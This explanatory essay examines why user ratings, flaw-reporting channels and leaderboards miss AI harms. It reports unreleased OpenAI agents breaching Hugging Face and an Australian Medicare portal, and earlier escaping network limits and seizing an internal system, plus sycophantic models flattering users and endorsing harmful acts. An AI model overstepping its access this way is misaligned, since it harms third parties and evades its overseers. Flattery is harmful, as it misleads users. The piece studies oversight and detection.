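Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record whether a user liked an answer but not what the user was trying to do. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that collects both. Students chose which ChatGPT conversations to submit, and for each one the extension asked for its purpose, how it had gone, a rating from 1 to 5 and a link to the full text. Over two weeks, 26 students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 were usable.

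The average rating was 4.19, but about 23% of the conversations failed to do what the student wanted. The ratings did reflect this, since failed conversations averaged 3.02 and the rest averaged 4.54. But a company that looked only at the overall average would miss the failures, because the successes outnumbered them.

Some failures did not show up even in individual ratings. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, then noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Of the conversations with follow-up messages, 30% failed, compared with 12% of those without. Many of these students were trying to fix a bad answer, but a company might take their long conversations as a sign that people enjoy its product.

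The students chose which conversations to report, so the 23% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails. It also leaves out failures the students didn't notice, because the researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating suggested one. The researchers found seven cases of factual error and thought the true number was probably higher.

### Where a report goes

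Suppose the teacher who found the muddled stories wants someone to fix the problem. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. The teacher's main options look like this:

| Channel | Who reads the report | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button | The developer, if anyone | Nothing in particular |
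| OpenAI's form for reporting content | The developer | Follow its own policy |
| Bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting security weaknesses | The developer's security staff, often through a company such as Bugcrowd | Follow the programme's own rules |
| Incident database, such as the AI Incident Database | The database's editors, then anyone who looks it up | Nothing, since the report goes to someone else |

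The button is the easiest option to use, but OpenAI wouldn't learn from a click that two stories had been mixed up. The company might also use the click to train later models, which can cause other problems. The content form is for safety incidents and the bug bounty is for security weaknesses, so a garbled story might not qualify for either. Even security researchers can find the rules confusing. Google lists four kinds of attack that use prompts, but its bounty programme accepts only three.

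The AI Incident Database accepts a wider range of problems and allows anonymous reports, which only three of the 12 systems do. An entry there could help other teachers and give researchers evidence of a pattern, but OpenAI wouldn't have to answer it. California's rule on reporting critical safety incidents wouldn't help either, because it covers only severe cases and the developer makes the report.

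Longpre and colleagues compare the design of the forms but not how many reports each channel receives or how many lead to a fix, so the teacher can't tell which channel is worth the effort. The researchers also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they get or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model might have the same flaw.

Their own system, FLARE-AI, defines flaws broadly, following work some of them published in 2025. A person reporting a flaw first says whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the person to the proper authorities, because even keeping the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the person fills in at least six fields and can send the same report to several developers, databases and security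 agencies at once.

This would save a lot of work for someone who has found a trick that gets past several companies' safeguards. It would also give the teacher somewhere to report the garbled stories. But companies still wouldn't have to act on the reports. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They consulted 49 experts while designing it, so we know less about how well it would work for a schoolteacher.

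A patient who uses a hospital's chatbot would find it harder to report a fault. Developers want to know which version of a model produced the fault and how the person reached it, but the patient may not know which company made the model. The patient would sensibly complain to the hospital, whose staff would then have to recognise that the developer was responsible and pass the complaint on.

### What has changed since companies began asking users

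A few years ago, large companies were only starting to invite users to look for faults. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had tried it. The interviewees wanted to find their teams' blind spots, understand how users experienced the faults, and gather evidence that would help them argue for fairness work inside their companies.

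Teams had trouble finding people with the right background and guiding them without passing on the team's blind spots. Counting votes could hide the bias they were looking for. If nine teachers have never heard of a bamboo stamp and the tenth knows the picture is wrong, a majority vote will approve the picture. Some companies worried about bad publicity and legal risk, and the profit motive could work against protecting small groups.

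Users now have more ways to report a fault. Twitter's 2021 competition was a one-off, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now have regular reporting channels, and staff from all three advised on FLARE-AI. Tools such as MonitrLLM also let a group of users collect evidence without a company's invitation. But many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed, so ordinary users probably know even less about them. The Hawai'i workshops suggest that finding the right people is still difficult.

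### Who does the work, and who can refuse to fix it

Li and colleagues analysed 17,984 tweets from four cases in which users examined an algorithm, including Twitter's image cropping and the Apple Card. Most participants posted only once. Short, angry posts can still help by spreading the news and putting pressure on the company. But only a few people do the careful testing, and the faults they test depend partly on what catches the public's attention.

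In January 2019, more than a year and a half before Madland's post, a Twitter user pointed out that a preview of two women and two men had cut off both women's heads but neither man's. Hardly anyone joined in, and the complaint had little effect. That user and Madland had similar numbers of followers, so fame doesn't explain the difference in response. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias in 2020, but they leave the question open.

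Users usually do this work unpaid. The Hawai'i teachers got a $40 gift card for attending a workshop, but nobody pays them for checking a chatbot's lesson plans, and some felt they had to check everything. The Eticas Foundation, which works on algorithm auditing, objects that end-user audits and bounties shift the burden onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* also notes that users often lack the skills, time and resources, but proposes better tools as the answer. Both have a point. IndieLabel cut the work to half an hour, but users still had to spend that time on a company's product.

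The reports also take work to interpret. In 11 of the 45 failed conversations in the MonitrLLM study, researchers couldn't tell exactly what had gone wrong even with the full text and the student's notes. A developer with only a thumbs-down would have much less information.

Even a clear and well-supported report may not get a problem fixed. In 2020, users of Portrait AI, an app that turns photographs into old-fashioned paintings, noticed that it made people of colour look white. The developer added an apology to the app's description, explained that the training pictures were mostly of Europeans, and promised to fix the problem soon. The problem was still there when Li and colleagues wrote their paper, and by then people had installed the Android version more than a million times.

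## Why do users sometimes approve of what harms them?

Portrait AI's users could see that the app had got their faces wrong. Faults that please people are harder to catch, because users rate them highly instead of reporting them. The best-documented example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. In April 2025, both the users and the staff who tried out a new version of ChatGPT failed to catch it.

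### The GPT-4o update

The new version was an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. The model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

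For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Others involved fresher data and the model's memory of its users.

OpenAI then tested the combined version. Results generally looked good on the offline evaluations, which are standard sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding. They also looked good in the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI recorded their ratings and usage. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users, and none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy.

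OpenAI's own expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. The company chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend OpenAI monitored how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. As well as flattering people, the model was confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

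### How a reward for approval favours agreement

Suppose someone describes a quarrel with their sister and asks who was right. The model can take their side or tell them they were partly at fault. In this invented example, 80% of users give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes their side, and 60% give one to a candid answer. A separate signal for quality gives the candid answer 0.9 and the agreeable answer 0.7. If approval has a weight of *w* and quality has the remaining weight of 1 − *w*, the total rewards are:

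- Candid answer: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.6*w* = 0.9 − 0.3*w*
- Agreeable answer: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.7 + 0.1*w*

The candid answer scores higher when *w* is below 0.5. Above that, the agreeable answer scores higher and training makes it more common, even though most users liked the candid one too. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting the model to flatter users.

The example fits OpenAI's explanation that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, and that this signal had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published the explanation a week after the launch and called it an early assessment, so the thumbs data may have mattered less than the explanation suggests.

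Users can rate an answer as soon as they have read it, when they know whether it was pleasant but may not yet know whether the advice was any good. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are still useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. If a company trains a model to win approval and then tests whether users approve of it, we would expect a good result whether or not the model has become more helpful.

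The testers came closer to the truth, but their warning was too vague for managers to know what was wrong or how much it mattered. Users also helped expose the fault. OpenAI lists their feedback among the signals it was watching that weekend, but doesn't say how much difference it made. So the case is weak evidence that staff judge better than users, and stronger evidence that OpenAI needed a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add one, and to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

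### What flattery does to people's judgement

The update was fully released for only a few days, and OpenAI's account doesn't measure how it affected anyone. The most direct evidence on that question comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

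Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did on average. This figure covers general requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate for those posts was zero. Since nothing can be 49% more than zero, the figure is best read as a gap in percentage points.

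The models sided with the poster on 51% of the Reddit posts. In a third set of prompts, which described harmful actions such as forging a signature, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. They rarely did so bluntly. For example, one user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed and asked whether this was wrong. A model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

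The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, and registered their plans in advance. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a single reply that either took their side or disagreed with them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how far the sycophantic group's average differed from the other group's on a seven-point scale.

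| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels. But even in these conflicts, one conversation raised people's belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had received a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

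People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated the replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. A company that compared the two versions in an A/B test would probably have released the sycophantic one.

Sycophantic replies affected people's judgement just as much when written in a neutral, machine-like style, so a warm tone didn't explain the effect. People trusted replies labelled as AI less than replies labelled as human, but the AI label didn't make the replies any less influential. According to Stanford, participants also rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective, so people can miss a chatbot's flattery even when they know that chatbots flatter.

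### How far the experiments go

Cheng and colleagues compared replies that endorsed the user's actions with replies that disapproved of them. They did not include neutral replies, because participants often took those as agreement. Some of the difference in effect could therefore come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves, rather than from sycophantic replies making them more certain.

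In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right, and hearing so from a model would not have harmed them. The imagined conflicts partly avoid this problem because the forum's users had already judged the person to be in the wrong, though those users have their own norms and biases. All the participants were based in the US. The researchers measured participants' intentions right after they read a reply or finished a chat, and didn't follow up to see who apologised or whether any relationship suffered.

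In a letter to the journal *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, also objected that people flatter each other too, so strangers on the internet may be a poor standard for how people give advice in real life. A friend would probably be gentler. The researchers replied that the right comparison depends on whether someone uses a chatbot as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider, and that they had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict. They found similar results with paid online workers instead of Reddit users, but left open how the models would compare with friends. Simanaitis (2026) quotes both the letter and the reply in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

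This objection weakens the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but it doesn't affect the three experiments, which compared two kinds of reply with each other.

### When the public ranks the models

Developers also compete for users' approval in public. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are their scores. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

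In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the version Meta released to the public lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

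*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) looked for wider problems, using data on two million votes and 243 models. It found that a few companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. This can raise the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by chance and the company can pick the highest.

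Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. Companies can use this data to learn what voters like. When the researchers trained a model on a mix that was 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, up from 23.5% with no Arena data.

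Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the site. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that voters saw one of Cohere's models unusually rarely. Arena rejected much of the paper. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as its systems could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It also pointed out that an AI model, not people, judges the related test. It calculated that picking the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes gradually remove the advantage. Eleven points would raise a model's chance of beating an equal from 50% to about 52%.

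If Arena's calculation is right, luck explains little of a high ranking. But a model that has learned to please voters will keep its advantage as new votes come in, because the new voters will like it too. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying that if testing helps companies "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is true if what people vote for is good for them, an assumption that failed with GPT-4o.

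### What Arena has changed

Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. In May 2026 it corrected a new set of votes for two biases, one of which favoured the answer on the left. It now publishes a list of its retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

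They had also asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does neither. Companies can still test several versions, see the results privately and receive conversation data to help improve their models.

More importantly, Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of agents that draws on evidence from real work, such as whether users download the files an agent makes or have to repeat a request. In October it added an Alignment Index, which covers faults such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Users would have had trouble spotting such faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, so checking an agent's work is better than asking whether the user was pleased. Arena did not name sycophancy among the faults at the launch.

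### Stars and laboratory tests

In *Navigating by the Stars* (2016), Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein compared shoppers' average ratings on Amazon for 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that buys and tests products.

Star ratings and test scores agreed poorly. If one product had more stars than another in the same category, the chance that it also had the better test score was only 57%, compared with 50% by chance. Many averages came from too few ratings to mean much. Ratings also failed to predict how well products held their resale value, and they were higher for expensive products and premium brands even after the researchers allowed for test scores. Yet shoppers relied heavily on the stars to judge quality.

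The *Journal of Consumer Research* published three critical commentaries with the paper. Itamar Simonson questioned whether shoppers care much about the performance that laboratories measure. Russell Winer and Peter Fader thought the low agreement was neither surprising nor important. Robert Kozinets objected that average star ratings capture only a narrow part of what people write and learn in reviews. The researchers agreed that the averages are narrow, but insisted that shoppers do care about objective performance and treat the stars as evidence of it.

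Whether buyers' approval is a good guide to quality depends on the product. Someone who buys a desk lamp and likes the way it looks has not made a mistake, even if the lamp does poorly in laboratory tests. Someone who buys a smoke alarm can say whether it was easy to fit and whether it goes off when they make toast, but most buyers never learn how quickly it would detect a fire. That part of its quality is a credence good for them, and they could give a faulty alarm five stars because it rarely makes a sound.

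Ratings can do more damage to a chatbot than to a smoke alarm. A manufacturer might take years to redesign an alarm in response to reviews, but OpenAI used users' ratings directly in training and changed the model for everyone within two days.

### Are users entitled to what they like?

One could reply that adults can decide what kind of chatbot they want. Someone who comes home after a bad day may want sympathy rather than a list of their mistakes, and no engineer can judge that better than they can. Meng warned that a less sycophantic model might also seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use, which could put people off. A developer that overrules its users because it thinks it knows what is good for them also claims a lot of authority over their private lives.

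This argument works well for tone, length and emojis, where an answer is good mostly because people like it. It also works when people know they are getting sympathy and any harm would fall on them alone. A chatbot could let them choose between a supportive answer and a frank one.

The reply is much weaker when people think they are getting something else. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If someone asks for an honest opinion, gets flattery and gives it a thumbs-up because they think it is honest, their approval doesn't show that they prefer flattery. Winecoff, in *Artificial Sweeteners*, draws a similar distinction between what serves users' goals and what feels good in the moment, and suggests that developers work with users to tell the two apart.

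The reply also doesn't cover harm to other people. If a chatbot persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, this harms her too, but she can't rate the conversation. A user's preferences can also affect other users. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o on everyone's clicks, people who had always wanted blunt answers got the flattering version too.

Developers might dismiss any preference they dislike as a mistake. They could reduce this risk by checking what happens after the conversation. A hospital could ask patients to rate its chatbot immediately, then ask a month later whether they had taken their tablets as prescribed. If the patients who gave the highest ratings were the ones who had stopped taking their tablets, the hospital would have a reason to distrust the ratings without relying on its staff's opinion of what patients ought to like. It would still need to rule out other explanations,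 since patients who already wanted to stop may have enjoyed hearing that they could.

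## Which harms can users and the public not see?

Many harms from AI never appear in the conversations users see, or look normal when they do. By contrast, a patient who gives a flattering chatbot five stars has at least read the answer that misleads them.

### How harms stay hidden

Some harms are too rare for any one person to notice. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave an example in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999). In pre-licensing trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with 1 of 4,633 other infants. That difference could easily have been chance. The agency recommended suspending the vaccine only after about 1.5 million doses and 15 reports of the same blockage. Later research put the risk at roughly one in 10,000, so most paediatricians would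 never have seen a case.

Harm can also appear long after its cause. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the drop. But if the doctors were losing their skill, their patients had no way to tell, because a missed growth can take years to become a cancer.

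From 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen sold about 480,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and limited pollution only during them. *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the extra pollution would cause about 59 early deaths. Drivers had no reason to complain, and the harm was spread so thinly over millions of people that no family could have traced a death to the cars.

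Discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares many cases. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much patients would cost, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A Black patient whom the program didn't select couldn't know that it had selected a white patient who was no sicker.

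In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's customers couldn't see the harm because it fell on others. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the breach didn't affect its customers' data or its products, so someone using ChatGPT that week wouldn't have noticed it. The other incident, at an Australian government website, also stayed hidden because OpenAI knew about it for about four weeks before telling anyone affected.

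Some harms are too severe to learn about through repetition. The space shuttle flew safely 24 times before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher risks and managers the lower ones. After the accident, NASA could ground the fleet and redesign the faulty part, but an engineered pandemic that killed a large share of humanity would leave little chance to apply any lessons.

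### What a year without trouble tells one user

The rates here are invented, as an illustration. Suppose that a careful developer's chatbot causes one serious harm in every 100,000 conversations, and a careless developer's chatbot causes ten. A user who has 500 conversations a year has this chance of meeting at least one harm:

- Careful developer: 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500 ≈ 0.5%
- Careless developer: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 4.9%

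About 95% of the careless developer's users would therefore see nothing wrong all year. After such a year, a user who initially thought they were equally likely to have either chatbot should be about 51% confident that they had the careful one. If they did encounter a harm, they should be about 91% confident that they had the careless one. But fewer than one in 20 users would encounter one even if everyone used the careless developer's chatbot.

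Someone who has seen no harm in *n* conversations can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it can be used when nobody knows the possible rates in advance. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* harmless conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

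After 500 conversations without harm, a user can rule out only rates above 3/*n*, or 0.6%. That is 600 harms per 100,000 conversations, 60 times the careless developer's rate. To rule out the careless rate, the user would need 30,000 clean conversations, which would take 60 years at 500 a year. The shuttle's 24 safe flights could rule out only a failure rate above about 12%, so they didn't help anyone choose between the engineers' estimate and the managers'.

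The calculation also assumes that the conversations carry similar risks and that the user would recognise a harm. Someone who asks a chatbot only for recipes learns almost nothing about how it responds to a suicidal teenager, even after many conversations.

### Adding up a million users' reports

Pooling helps because the few users who meet a harm can pass on what they know. If each developer has a million users with 500 conversations a year, the same invented rates give these totals:

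| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500 million | 500 million |
| Harms | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Reports, if users report 1% of harms at both | 50 | 500 |
| Reports, if users report 10% at the careful developer and 1% at the careless one | 500 | 500 |

With equal reporting rates, the two developers are easy to tell apart even though 99% of the harms go unreported. Allowing for chance, the careful developer would usually have between about 36 and 64 reports, and the careless developer between about 456 and 544.

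The number of harms users report depends partly on how easy it is to report them. A careful developer might put a simple reporting form in its chatbot and answer every message, while a careless one hides the form in a help page. The careful developer could then receive as many reports as its rival even if its chatbot caused less harm, and if it made reporting easier still, it would look worse. Reporting rates in other fields are low and uneven. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of drugs' side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported.

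Mistaken reports also make developers harder to compare. If users wrongly complain once in every 100,000 conversations, each developer gets another 5,000 reports, bringing the totals to 5,050 and 5,500. The careful developer would then look worse if its users made mistaken complaints 10% more often. Someone has to check the reports, or at least a random sample, and know how many conversations took place. Developers have that number, but public incident databases don't.

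Pooling reports can't reveal harms that nobody recognises. Reports about RotaShield were useful because a blocked bowel sends an infant to hospital, where a doctor can diagnose it and look up the vaccination date. The Black patients whom the hospital program passed over had no such sign that they had been harmed. Even a million of them might have reported nothing, because the evidence of bias was in records that only the hospitals and researchers could compare.

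### Who noticed two breaches in 2026

The breaches at Hugging Face and the Australian government website both happened while OpenAI was training or testing agents that it had not released.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI linked it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
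| Victim learned of the breach | By 16 July | 11 September, from an email sent on 10 September |
| Public learned of the breach | 16 July | 24 September |
| Public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to separate real warnings from routine activity, detected the first intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made it public on 16 July, and said that the company had informed law enforcement and that nobody yet knew which model was behind the attack. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a summary in an incident database, attributes the breach to an autonomous agent and names no developer.

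OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems started a separate investigation. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI's public announcement came five days after Hugging Face's, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

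OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. Staff took the system offline, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff had far better access than Hugging Face's but didn't recognise what the signals meant.

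In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI itself found the breach, but only when it searched records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August.

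On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about the breach. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see the message until almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and didn't mention the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that Altman hadn't known about it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

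The contrast is partly because the Hugging Face breach was more visible. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, while the Australian breach seems to have lasted about an hour. The Australian breach was also much less harmful. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor". The portal was an old system, so the case is a poor guide to how well governments protect their more sensitive data.

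Even so, Kwon agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had by then warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its search for other incidents covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. No user, journalist or regulator could have run that search without OpenAI's records.

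Outsiders have to trust the results of such searches. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic told the same inquiry it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government system. That is useful evidence if Anthropic's search would have detected a breach, but nobody outside the company can easily check whether it would have.

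### Who has to tell the victim?

At the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that it was up to them whether to notify the authorities. Australia's data breach law didn't cover this case. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* explains that the duty to notify applies only to an "eligible data breach", which broadly means a breach of personal information likely to cause someone serious harm. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had accessed any personal information.

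The duty also falls on the organisation that holds the data. If patients' records had leaked, the legal duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which hadn't noticed the breach, and not on the company whose agent caused it. An audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* found that between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time.

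Kwon said OpenAI had waited so it could understand more of the facts. That is a fair reason for a short delay, since a vague warning can send a victim's staff looking in the wrong place. But OpenAI took about four weeks. In a case against the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs, an Australian court held that two to three days was a practicable time to notify the regulator under the privacy law, partly because the notice doesn't need much detail (JWS, 2025). Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". After adding real-time monitoring, the company warned the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours.

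On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the portal breach. One is to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents, but the review creates no duty and sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government separately announced that it would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce the rule. These plans were not yet law in early December.

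A duty to report incidents could discourage developers from looking hard for them. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) discusses the final report of a parliamentary committee that proposed barring regulators from using information a company was required to disclose as grounds for penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently. This gives up some punishment in exchange for earlier warnings, which seems reasonable when the developer may be the only one who knows about an incident.

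A House of Commons committee listed the lack of compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The United States had no general federal duty to report incidents in October 2026, and California's duty covers only severe ones. A developer might therefore be able to keep a quiet breach of a statistics website secret in all three countries.

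### What specialists also struggle to see

The rule of three applies to specialists as well. A tester who runs 3,000 ordinary conversations and finds no harm can rule out only rates above one in 1,000. Testers can find more failures by concentrating on dangerous requests, but then they measure only how a model handles the dangers they thought of. They also rarely have the years needed to watch a slow harm develop.

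Specialists have a clearer advantage over users and the public when a harm shows up only in comparisons. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the bias in the hospital program because they had thousands of patients' scores along with their medical records. Volkswagen's deception came to light after researchers measured the cars' pollution on ordinary roads instead of in a laboratory. Both groups had data from real use, which a specialist testing a chatbot before release doesn't have.

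To assess harms that a developer hasn't disclosed, specialists depend on what the developer lets them examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to review the Hugging Face breach. It limited the review to events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the alert that staff set aside in June and the days when OpenAI didn't know its own agents were responsible.

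The risk of catastrophe is the hardest to judge, because there is no failure rate to measure before the first one. Specialists have to reason from near misses and similar technologies. Feynman estimated the space shuttle's risk from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. He thought great care might bring the risk below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimates had been much closer than the managers'. Specialists have no comparable record of attempts to keep very capable AI systems under human control.

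## What do opinion surveys and company consultations measure?

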